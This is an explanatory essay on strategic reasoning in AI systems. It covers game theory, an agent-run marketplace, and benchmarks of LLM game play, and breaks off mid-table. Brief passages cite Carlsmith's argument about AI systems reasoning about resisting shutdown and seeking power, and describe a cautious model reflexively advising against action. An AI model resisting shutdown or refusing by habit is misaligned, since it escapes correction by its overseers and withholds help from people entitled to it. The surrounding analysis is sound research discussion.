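# Strategic reasoning in AI systems: what it is, how it bears on negotiation, deterrence and governance, and whether to improve it for safety

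## Games, bargains and threats: the ideas needed

Strategic reasoning means choosing an action by working out what other reasoning actors believe, want and will do, and how one's own action changes that. It is useful for haggling with a car dealer, who will respond to each offer, but not for planning a route around a fallen tree. Mathematicians developed game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on several parties at once, in the 1940s and 1950s, and economists and nuclear strategists soon used it. Whether AI systems have this skill now matters too, because people have started to let these systems deal with each other on their behalf.

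Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which copies of Claude, the company's language model, bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. After that, no human intervened. One employee wanted a bicycle of any kind, and another was selling a folding bike that was about ten years old and needed some repair. The seller's agent asked for $75. The buyer's agent pointed to the tyres and a faulty latch and offered $55. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. Every dollar that one agent gained for its owner was a dollar lost by the other owner.

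Developers are building AI assistants that shop, trade and help doctors with diagnosis, and people already take advice from language models on decisions large and small. Anthropic suspects that there will soon be more commerce between agents. When both sides of a deal leave it to software, it matters how well each side's software reasons about the other's.

A language model is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to work through a problem before answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effect and adapt to the feedback. Such an agent consists of a language model and a "harness", ordinary code that assembles the model's instructions, calls outside tools, keeps track of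 the task and repeats the cycle until the task is done. In the bike sale, the surrounding code gave each agent its turn to post a listing, make an offer or close a deal on the company's messaging platform.

The last term is alignment. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of alignment as AI systems that perform their tasks well and also act in keeping with human intentions, social norms and ethical constraints. In a narrower sense, a system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, including when it could do otherwise. Alignment in this sense does not remove conflict, since both bike agents could have been perfectly aligned with their owners and still have been opponents over the price.

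### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, the payoffs that follow from every combination of actions, and the information each player has when choosing. A strategy is a player's full plan for what to do in every possible situation. If all players move once, at the same time, a strategy is a choice of one action or of probabilities for choosing among several. A player's payoffs are numbers that rank the outcomes from that player's point of view. They need not be selfish. For example, a charity's payoff can be the number of children it vaccinates.

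A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', so no player can gain by changing only their own. For two players with payoff functions u₁ and u₂, the pair (a, b) is an equilibrium if u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every alternative a′ that the first player has, and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every alternative b′ that the second has. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but its outcome can still be bad for every player.

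The prisoner's dilemma is the standard demonstration. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences on firearms charges. Staying silent is cooperating (with the accomplice) and confessing is defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from best to worst, and the row player's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

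| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players cooperate, each gets 3, but either could get 5 by switching to defection, so this cell is not an equilibrium. If only Column defects, Row gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting too, so that cell is not an equilibrium either. The same is true for Column when only Row defects. If both defect, each gets 1 and would drop to 0 by switching alone. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation.

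The players barely have to think about each other to reach this outcome. Row earns more by defecting whether Column cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs. Defecting in a single round is therefore poor evidence that a player understands how others think.

Repeating the game changes this. Suppose that after every round there is a fixed probability p of another one, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns a player 3/(1 − p) on average. Defecting at once earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + p/(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/2. If another round is at least as likely as not, neither player gains by defecting first, because losing future cooperation outweighs or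 cancels the immediate gain, so the players can keep cooperating without a contract.

Cooperation can break down if both players know which round is the last. Neither has later rounds to protect, so both defect in that round. Knowing this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, explained that people cannot be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves. More reasoning by both players can leave both worse off. With the payoffs above, two players who carried the argument all the way through would collect 100 points each, while two who never thought of it could collect 300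 each.

### Chicken, and the value of moving first

Swapping the two lowest payoffs, so that yielding alone gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0, produces the game of chicken. The name comes from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, gives the example of two countries that dispute a territory. Each can mobilise its army or hold back. A country that mobilises alone takes the territory without a fight, but if both mobilise, war is likely.

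| | Column holds back | Column mobilises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Row mobilises** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here each country's best action is the opposite of the other's. Holding back is better if the other country mobilises (1 rather than 0), and mobilising is better if it holds back (5 rather than 3). So there are two equilibria in which exactly one country mobilises, and each country prefers the one in which it does. In a third equilibrium, each country mobilises at random with probability 2/3, which leaves the other indifferent between its two actions, and both mobilise in 4 cases out of 9. If the country that backs down received 2 instead of 1, the probability would fall to 1/2, and both would mobilise in 1 case out of 4. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes more generally that, for plausible payoffs, improving the loser's outcome makes war less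 likely.

In chicken, a player can gain by committing first. If Row mobilises irreversibly and Column sees this in time, Column can choose only between payoffs of 1 and 0. Column takes the 1, and Row gets 5. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver makes the same kind of commitment. Committing first gains nothing in a single prisoner's dilemma, where the other player would defect anyway, and if both drivers do it in chicken, they crash. It is also rarely obvious which game a real dispute resembles. The same quarrel over territory becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a government finds the humiliation of backing down worse than war.

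### Zero-sum and mixed-motive games

In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. No outcome is better for both players than another, so they have nothing to agree on. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game gets at least the equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does. For example, someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability cannot lose in the long run, even to an opponent who knows the plan.

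In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Examples are the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the bike sale, where buyer and seller both wanted a deal but disagreed about the price. In these games an equilibrium strategy no longer carries that guarantee. In chicken, Row mobilises in one equilibrium and Column mobilises in another, and if each plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, they get the war that both wanted to avoid. A player therefore has to know the equilibria and also judge which one the other side expects.

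That judgement is hard to reduce to calculation. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name a positive whole number, with a prize if their partner named the same one. Any matching pair is an equilibrium, so the theory leaves infinitely many answers open. Most people said 1. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Schelling thought that formal deduction could not settle what understandings people will reach in such games, just as it could not prove a joke funny. If he was right, an AI system could solve every payoff table correctly and still misjudge the people or other systems it is dealing with.

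### What bargainers know and what binds them

A party's reservation value is the worst deal it would accept. A tenant who can rent an equally good flat next door for $1,000 a month will not pay more than that for this one. If the landlord would rather leave it empty than accept less than $900, both would accept any rent from $900 to $1,000. The range does not determine the rent, because at any point in it at least one side would have accepted a worse deal.

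Usually neither side knows the range, because each has private information, something it knows and the other does not. A job applicant knows whether she has a second offer. The employer can't reliably find out by asking, because an applicant without one gains by hinting that she has one. The economist John Harsanyi extended Nash's equilibrium to games like this, in which players are unsure of each other's payoffs. In the bike sale, the buyer's agent gave away some of its private information by announcing a budget of up to $100 in its opening post, before the seller's agent had named a price.

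A commitment is a step that limits one's own future choices so that others can rely on them or fear them. Schelling, who discusses the idea in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A shopper makes a commitment by sending a friend to a flea market with $50 in cash and no card, and a company does the same on a larger scale by appointing a negotiator with limited powers. An AI agent with no authority to exceed a set price could serve the same purpose, provided the other side could verify the limit.

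Credibility is the degree to which others believe that a threat or promise will be carried out. Parents who threaten to turn the car round on the way to the beach have little credibility, because the children know that their parents want to go too. A threat or promise is more credible when backing down would hurt the person who made it, as when a politician makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Reinhard Selten, another economist, brought credibility into the theory with a stricter kind of equilibrium, the subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires each player's plan to be a best reply at every later stage of the game, including stages that the players never expect to reach. This rules out many equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. Schelling's account of nuclear threats also starts from the difficulty of making such threats credible.

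Game theorists developed these ideas for people, firms and states, and the theory leaves open several questions about AI systems. One is what strategic reasoning consists of in a machine, and how to distinguish it from persuasiveness or a good memory for textbook games. Another is how it affects dealings between actors, including who gets the better price, whether they reach a deal at all, and how often a threat ends in a fight. If the effects are large, developers and governments have to decide whether anyone should try to improve it, because the skill that keeps one actor out of a ruinous mistake could help another to exploit everyone else.

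## What counts as strategic reasoning, and what does not

A couple want to buy a house from a woman who has already moved and is paying two mortgages until she sells. They work out that she cares about speed and believes most buyers need months to arrange a loan. They predict that she would rather have $390,000 now than $400,000 in the autumn, so they offer $390,000 and a quick completion. They attach a letter from their bank so that she will expect them to keep to the date. If she turns them down within the hour, they have probably misjudged something; perhaps she has another buyer.

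The couple did everything that strategic reasoning involves: they modelled what the seller believes and wants, predicted her move, chose a reply, shaped her expectations with a signal, and had reason to revise their model after a surprise. Let a be an action open to the reasoner and b a possible response. P(b | a) is the probability the reasoner assigns to b if they do a, and u(a, b) is the resulting payoff. The reasoner looks for the action a with the highest value of Σ P(b | a) · u(a, b), summed over all responses b. They estimate the probabilities by modelling the other party and predicting her response. A signal changes these probabilities, as the bank letter makes the seller more likely to accept the same price. A surprise is a response to which the reasoner had assigned a low probability, and it gives them grounds to change P.

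Some situations involve only part of this. If everyone chooses secretly and at the same moment, one player's action cannot influence the others, so P(b | a) equals P(b). If the players never meet again, they have little use for a revised model. But strategic reasoning always requires a model of the others. A hiker choosing a route also weighs payoffs by probabilities, but this is not strategic reasoning, because the probabilities concern the weather, which forms no expectations about the hiker. A practical test of whether someone is reasoning strategically is to keep the payoffs fixed, change what the other party believes, wants or is likely to do, and see whether the choice changes when it should.

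### Guessing two thirds of the average

A simple game shows why skill at strategic reasoning differs from knowing the equilibrium. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average of all the numbers.

Suppose a player ignores what the others might do and picks at random, or picks 50 because it is in the middle. Someone who expects everyone else to play this way expects an average of 50 and names two-thirds of that, 33.3. Someone who expects everyone else to name 33.3 names 22.2, and further steps lead to 14.8 and 9.9. Economists call this level-k thinking. A level-k player takes k steps and names 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows.

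The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0. If the highest number anyone names is above 0, two thirds of the average must be less than that number, so whoever named it would have had a better chance with a smaller one.

An equilibrium player who names 0 loses to 15 people who each think one step and name 33.3. The average is 31.25, and two thirds of that is 20.8, which is closer to 33.3 than to 0, so the 15 share the prize. Naming 22 would have won outright. The equilibrium player followed the argument all the way through, but the argument assumed that everyone else would do the same.

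Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play this version in four groups. In the first round the average choice was 36.7, so the best choice was about 25, close to the number that two steps of reasoning give. About a quarter of the players chose a number near it, and nobody chose 0. One in ten chose a number above 67, although two thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7.

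Two newspapers and a science magazine later asked their readers the same question, and *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared the results.

| Players | Entries | Average | Two thirds of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nagel's groups, first round | 67 | 36.7 | 24.5 |
| *Financial Times* (UK) | about 1,500 | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| *Expansión* (Spain) | about 3,700 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
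| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (Germany) | about 2,700 | 22.1 | 14.7 |

Readers had a week or two to think, and the *Financial Times* offered two return flights to New York or Chicago as its prize. In all three contests the most popular numbers were about 33, about 22 and the equilibrium (0, or 1 in *Expansión*, which did not allow 0). Nagel and colleagues suspect that the *Financial Times* also pushed its readers towards low numbers by printing an example in which 20 won. The best number depends on who else is playing and what they have read. Someone who had learned from the classroom games to say 25 would have guessed too high in every contest, and someone who said 0 too low.

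A single guess is limited evidence of how well a player reasons. A person who names 22 may be unable to think further, or may see the whole argument and expect the others to stop after one step. Nagel therefore treats a lower number as a sign that a player both behaves more strategically and believes the others are more strategic too. With only two players, the lower number is always closer to two thirds of the average, so 0 can't lose whatever the other player does, and a guess is no evidence of what a player expects the opponent to do.

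Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. In one group the median fell from 33 to 29, then 14, then 10. Nagel found little sign that players were reasoning more deeply as the rounds went on. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common choice stayed at about two steps. A simpler rule fitted better, in which players who had aimed too high relative to the previous average aimed lower next time, and players who had aimed too low aimed higher. On average, 73% of the adjustments went in the direction this rule predicts. So a player can get better at a game by correcting errors, without forming a better picture of the other players.

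Level-k thinking also predicts people's choices better in some situations than in others. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) found that it predicted well when everyone had the same information and a strong incentive to match what others did. It did much worse when players had private information or a weaker incentive to match. Bargainers nearly always have private information, so a good score in the guessing game is weak evidence about how someone will do in a negotiation.

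### Abilities that resemble it

Long-range planning doesn't have to involve any other reasoning actor. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the term "agentic planning" for using models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. Its examples include a trip from New York to San Francisco and working out the safest way to cut down a tree, neither of which requires much thought about anyone else's reasoning. A single throw of rock, paper, scissors against a friend with known habits does require thinking about the friend's reasoning, but it doesn't require a long plan.

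Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do. Strategic reasoning helps to decide whether such a change would be useful, and sometimes the best choice is to keep quiet. A language model can also persuade people by giving every reader the same well-written argument, without predicting how any particular reader will respond. Carlsmith lists business, military and political strategy separately from social persuasion and manipulation among the tasks that bring significant power to whoever does them very well.

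Deception means deliberately giving someone a false belief, so it is one way of shaping expectations. The couple's bank letter also shaped expectations, but it was genuine. Lying can be bad strategy, especially if the other side can check the claim or the two sides will deal with each other again. An AI system that makes a false statement because it has its facts wrong is neither deceiving anyone nor reasoning strategically.

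Cooperativeness is a disposition, separate from skill at strategic reasoning. The calculation that gives two selfish players a reason to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma also shows them when they would gain by defecting. In the formula, a kind player and a ruthless one can have identical probabilities P but different payoffs u, because the kind player also counts what happens to the partner. Better strategic reasoning improves P and the choice that follows from it, but does not by itself add concern for the partner to u.

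Carlsmith's term "strategic awareness" sounds the closest to strategic reasoning, but it means something different. His report examines the argument that AI systems with badly chosen objectives would seek power, since power helps with almost any objective. The argument applies only to systems that plan using a model of the world good enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. A system with strategic awareness could work out, roughly as well as a person could, what would happen if it resisted being switched off, and would use the answer in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board, yet it chooses moves against an opponent who is trying to beat it. Conversely, a system might understand that more computing power would help it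 and still be very bad at guessing whether a rival is bluffing.

Strategic awareness also differs from situational awareness, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes as an AI system's awareness of being an AI system and of whether it is in training or in use. A system could have this awareness without knowing what anyone else in a negotiation wants.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early statement of a broader idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists "strategizing" among the abilities that could make an AI system very powerful, alongside hacking and social manipulation. He means planning, forecasting and setting priorities in pursuit of distant goals, including against intelligent opposition. This includes outwitting an opponent, but also deciding what to aim for.

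### Judgement about large, one-off choices

That judgement is strategic competence, which means judging large, one-off courses of action well when feedback is sparse. A government needs it to decide whether to enter a war, and a company needs it to decide whether to build a more powerful AI system now. Both decisions depend on other actors, but also on facts about technology, the limits of one's own knowledge, and which aims to pursue, so someone could be excellent at the guessing game and still make these decisions badly.

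In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), the computer engineer Wei Dai compares strategic competence with philosophical competence. He says that reality gives little or no feedback on either high-level strategy or philosophy, and that training or testing either one depends on human evaluations. A chess program can learn from thousands of finished games which moves tend to win, but nobody can run the next ten years twice to compare two policies on AI. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog considers the biggest part of philosophy's challenge for AI to be that the answers are generally unverifiable.

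Dai thinks strategy may still be significantly easier, because people have a clearer idea of what they are aiming for and because high-level strategy is continuous with lower-level strategy, which is easier to train. The claim about clarity is plausible when the aims are settled. If a government wanted to avoid a war and got one, most people can agree that something went wrong, whereas philosophers can disagree about what would count as solving a problem. But people often disagree about the aims of the largest decisions, and then strategy loses much of this advantage. The claim about continuity is harder to judge. The first round of Nagel's game is a small one-off decision, and someone who had played many similar games would probably do better at it. But Dai gives no evidence on the empirical question of whether practice at short games with clear scores would help with a decision about the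 next decade.

An older dispute shows how little feedback there can be. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai discusses a plan that he attributes to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, in about 2013. The plan was for a small team to build an AI system that was both safe and powerful enough to alter the world. Dai argues that people could have known at the time that the plan was bad, even without knowing how hard it would be to make the system safe. A small team working fast and in secret could miss subtle dangers, and he points out that even published and widely reviewed cryptographic proofs have turned out years later to rest on false assumptions. A commenter replied that they would have wanted the plan to go ahead, given a real, thoroughly checked solution and a sane process for governing its use. The institute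 abandoned the plan, so there is no outcome that could settle the argument.

Dai also explains how strategic competence could exist without philosophical competence, and vice versa. On this view, part of being a good strategist is knowing what one is bad at, so good strategists who were bad at philosophy could realise that they might be making philosophical mistakes with terrible consequences, and so slow down risky technologies. People with the opposite strengths might avoid the philosophical mistakes but make strategic ones.

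People can also have the judgement but lack the power to act on it. One commenter on Dai's 2026 post wrote that plenty of people are already strategically competent, in the sense that they realise building superintelligence right now is not the best idea, but that they cannot coordinate the world. The comment also illustrates the problem with human evaluation, because someone who thought building superintelligence now was a good idea would count different people as competent.

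Some writers use the word "wisdom" for much of this. Forethought's introduction to an interview with Dai explains the wisdom of the most advanced AI systems as their philosophical and strategic competence. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) defines wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analytic techniques can't solve. These techniques can fail because the values involved can't be put on one scale, the possible outcomes can't be listed, or the situation is unlike anything in past experience. People handle such problems with rules of thumb, stories and analogies. These often conflict ("look before you leap", "he who hesitates is lost"), so people also need to manage them by looking for missing information, choosing between conflicting rules, and noticing when a rule has produced nonsense. Johnson and colleagues call this metacognition, and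 think AI systems are particularly weak at the kind that involves knowing one's limits and taking in other points of view.

One of Johnson and colleagues' examples of wisdom is a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and asks what might have caused it. This is also strategic competence. Another is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. This is wise, but it has little to do with strategy because there is no opponent and no bargain. A dictator could also have plenty of strategic competence without the concern for other people and the common good that most models of wisdom include. However, Johnson and colleagues suggest that looking after the common good may often be the best policy even for a selfish person, if the same people meet repeatedly or reputations matter. If so, wisdom and good strategy would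 often lead to the same choice, for different reasons.

### Hard cases

A poker solver computes a strategy for two-player poker by playing against itself many times. The result is a table of probabilities for betting, calling and folding in each situation. The program has no representation of its opponent when it plays, yet it bluffs at a rate that a good opponent can't exploit.

Carlsmith counts an AI system as a planner if it comes so close to planning that the difference doesn't matter for predicting its behaviour, whatever algorithm it uses. Whether the solver meets the same standard for strategic reasoning depends on its opponent. An observer could predict its play against an expert quite well by supposing that it thinks about what the expert will do. But against a beginner who folds whenever anyone bets, a strategic reasoner would soon be betting on every hand, while the solver would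 go on bluffing at its usual rate. Similarly, in rock, paper, scissors against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy wins a third of the throws, while paper wins all of them. So the solver is very good at a game without modelling its opponent or learning from surprises. In two-player poker, it only misses some winnings as a result. It could lose much more in a mixed-motive game, where the equilibrium doesn't offer the same protection against losses.

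A language model that has read about tit-for-tat can recommend it without reasoning strategically. Tit-for-tat is a rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This is good advice in many versions of the game, but not in all of them, and a model that gives it in every version is repeating a remembered rule. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, suppose that the chance of another round is only one in ten. Cooperating throughout with a tit-for-tat player then earns 3.3 points on average, and defecting throughout earns 5.1. Or suppose that players sometimes misread each other's moves. A single mistake can then make two tit-for-tat players punish each other in alternate rounds until another mistake intervenes, so it makes sense to forgive the occasional defection.

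Johnson and colleagues describe a similar risk in training for wisdom. If human judges reward only a system's outputs, the system may learn to copy a wise person's decisions without being wise. They recommend changing the surface details of tests taken from the psychology literature while keeping the structure of each problem, because the originals appear in the training data. Using a remembered rule can still be strategic reasoning, provided the reasoner notices when the other party or the situation no longer fits the rule. People rely on such rules constantly, and a negotiator who has to answer in ten seconds may have no alternative.

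Finally, if a company asks how to win a race to build some technology, advising it not to race can also be strategic reasoning. If staying out is an option, the company has to compare it with the others, and the comparison depends on what its rivals want and how they would respond. The adviser may also doubt that the company has described its situation correctly. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that many people building AI very fast doesn't mean that going very fast is the best selfish move, just as people can play chess hard at a tournament where all the prizes are for checkers. A company that wrongly believes it is in a race may do serious harm to other people and give up on persuading its rivals to slow down.

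An adviser can also say "don't play" out of habit. A language model that has learned to be cautious might say it to everyone, including a company that would lose nothing by entering and whose rivals have already agreed to binding limits. Asking the adviser what would change its mind helps to distinguish habit from strategic reasoning. A strategic reasoner could name facts about the rivals, such as what they believe about the company's plans or whether they could verify a promise to slow down, and would change its advice if those facts changed.

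## How strategic reasoning is measured in language models

Researchers usually test strategic reasoning in language models by having them play games. The simplest measure is how often a model plays the Nash equilibrium, but this works poorly when the other players don't play it too. In the guessing game, for example, the equilibrium is to name 0, which loses to people who reason only one step ahead. Another problem is that well-known games appear in the training data, so a model may do well by drawing on text about them rather than by reasoning. This applies to *GTBench* (2024), an early test suite in which models competed at ten widely known tasks, including board and card games.

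### Estimating depth from choices

In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimated how many steps of reasoning lay behind the choices of 22 models, rather than checking those choices against the equilibrium. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, lists 13 small games. Every model played each game 30 times.

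The method combines level-k thinking with random error. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-k player works out the expected payoff U of each action against players at lower levels, then chooses action a with probability

p(a) = exp(γ·k·U(a)) / Σ exp(γ·k·U(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Players choose an action more often the better it looks, and they make fewer mistakes the higher their level. The number γ measures how sharply players respond to payoffs in that particular game. Levels follow a Poisson distribution with an average of τ (tau), which Jia and colleagues report as the model's reasoning depth.

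Suppose one of two actions is worth a point more than the other whatever anyone else does, and γ is 1. A level-1 player picks the better action 73% of the time, a level-2 player 88% and a level-3 player 95%. Averaged over all levels, a model with τ = 1 picks it 69% of the time, or about 21 times in 30. With τ = 4, the figure is 94%, or about 28 times in 30. The researchers use counts like these to estimate the most likely τ.

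A model could get a τ of 4 in this example without thinking about its opponent, since the better action never depended on the opponent. γ is also unknown, and halving it while raising τ to 1.8 again predicts 69%. In a game this simple, we therefore can't tell from the choices whether a model reasons deeply but responds weakly to payoffs, or reasons less deeply but responds strongly. Games with more actions allow better estimates of both numbers.

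Three reasoning models led: OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of these, o3-mini came first or tied for first in 7 of the 13 games. But the estimates, which date from early 2025, varied widely with the kind of game. The table gives τ for the basic version of each game.

| Model | Zero-sum | Cooperation | Mixed-motive | Sequential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
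| o3-mini | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

On these numbers, o1 reasons most deeply of the 22 models in the zero-sum game but chooses almost at random in the mixed-motive game, which is of the prisoner's dilemma type. The second score may have little to do with its reasoning. Defecting gives a higher payoff in a single round, so the method counts every choice to cooperate as an error, even if the model understood the game and preferred to cooperate. The scores also have an upper limit. In each of two games with hidden information, six models have exactly the same τ of 4.225, probably because they chose the best action every time.

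The estimates of reasoning depth also changed with the prompt, even when the payoffs and the opponent stayed the same. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, raised the estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 1.1 to 4.3 in the basic zero-sum game but lowered it from 3.4 to 0.3 in the basic cooperation game. GPT-4o's estimate rose when the prompt gave it a female identity, and Gemini 2.0's fell when the prompt gave it some minority sexual orientations. Jia and colleagues also found that longer chains of reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions. They could compare models with people in only one game, where people ranked in the middle.

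Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing an opponent whose depth of reasoning they know. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), models play 40 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a program that reasons a fixed number of steps. The experimenters therefore know which replies are good and can check whether a model finds them. They also renamed the three actions, because models can favour a familiar label whatever it stands for.

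### Changing the payoffs of familiar games

A more direct way to separate reasoning from recall is to alter a famous game so that the famous answer is wrong. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, March 2026) did this with rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, testing six models from 2024 and 2025, including three versions of Claude Sonnet.

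In the altered version of rock, paper, scissors, beating rock with paper is worth three points instead of one. The table shows the row player's payoffs, and the column player's payoffs are the negatives of these.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Rock** | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then rock earns s − 3p on average, paper earns 3r − s, and scissors earns p − r. In equilibrium all three must earn the same, because otherwise the player would drop the worst one, and in a symmetric zero-sum game they must all earn 0. So s = 3p, s = 3r and p = r, which gives probabilities of 1/5 for rock, 1/5 for paper and 3/5 for scissors.

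In equilibrium, a player mostly chooses scissors, even though scissors never wins more than one point. Players avoid rock because it can lose three points, so paper rarely wins. This is easy to get wrong because paper can now win three points and so looks like the action to play more often.

The stronger models adapted better to the new payoffs, but many models still played each action about a third of the time and finished near zero points. Georgousis and colleagues interpret the near-zero totals as a failure to adapt. Two perfect players would also average zero, so the totals don't support that interpretation, though the action frequencies do. An opponent with a known habit would test adaptation better. Against a program that plays each action a third of the time, always playing paper would earn an average of 16 points over the 24 rounds, while the equilibrium strategy would average zero.

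For the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers began with payoffs of 4 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 6 and 1 when only one player defects. They then raised mutual cooperation to 6 and cut the lone defector's payoff to 4. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which a player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too. Over 16 rounds against copies of themselves, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 earned 64 points in the original game, which means they cooperated in every round. In the stag hunt they nearly always earned the maximum of 96. (The paper prints these totals under the caption of a third version, which changes only the names of the actions. Two copies of one model can't both earn 96 with those payoffs, so the caption is almost certainly wrong.)

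Tit-for-tat would do about as well as the models that seem to have adapted successfully. It earns 64 and 96 against a copy of itself, 31 against a program that always defects, and 54 or 56 against one that alternates between defecting and cooperating. With the plainest prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 29.8 against the program that always defects and 54.2 against the alternating one. Changing the payoffs therefore didn't separate reasoning from a remembered rule, because tit-for-tat works well in both games. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking, by contrast, averaged 63.4 of a possible 64 points against the alternating program, a score that requires defecting in almost every round. It also defected against copies of itself in the original game, which Georgousis and colleagues count as weaker play. Cooperation thus raises a model's score in their repeated game and lowers it in Jia and colleagues'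 single round, so neither score measures only skill.

Georgousis and colleagues conclude that changing only the names of the actions exposes fewer weaknesses than changing the payoffs. With new names, the stronger models played much as before, but Mistral Large became less consistent.

An altered game is a good test only if the answer a model remembers from the standard game is now a worse choice. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes one such version of each game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but in the altered version the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, and so should reject anything less. However, the same model plays both roles, so if it never makes a low offer, the responder never faces a choice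 where the remembered answer differs from the best one. The researchers separately ask the models whether they recognise each game.

Another control changes only how the game is presented. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs. The experimenters vary the persona, the wording of the instructions and the format in which a model sees earlier rounds. If cooperation rises or falls, the presentation caused it. A benchmark with a single prompt can't detect this effect.

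### Generating new games

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new two-player betting games, which they used instead of famous ones. The program randomly chooses the deck, hand sizes, betting order and many special rules, then discards games that run too long or give one seat a large advantage. A model is very unlikely to have seen a newly generated game, and the researchers can generate harder games when models get too good at the current ones.

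One game uses eight cards: the tens, jacks, queens and kings of two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips, and pays three chips to enter. After a first round of betting, each player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50% risk of paying a chip. Both players then draw another card, and whoever has more chips secretly gets another peek. At the end, a pair of jacks adds three points and each king subtracts three. General knowledge of poker helps, but nobody has published a strategy for this game.

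The researchers chose 50 games and ran 40,412 matches among 12 models. Each match was a single deal, and each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats. They gave each model a strength α, fitted so that αᵢ − αⱼ came as close as possible to the average chip margin between models i and j. The strengths average zero across the 12 models.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Strength | 95% interval |
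| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | April–May | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
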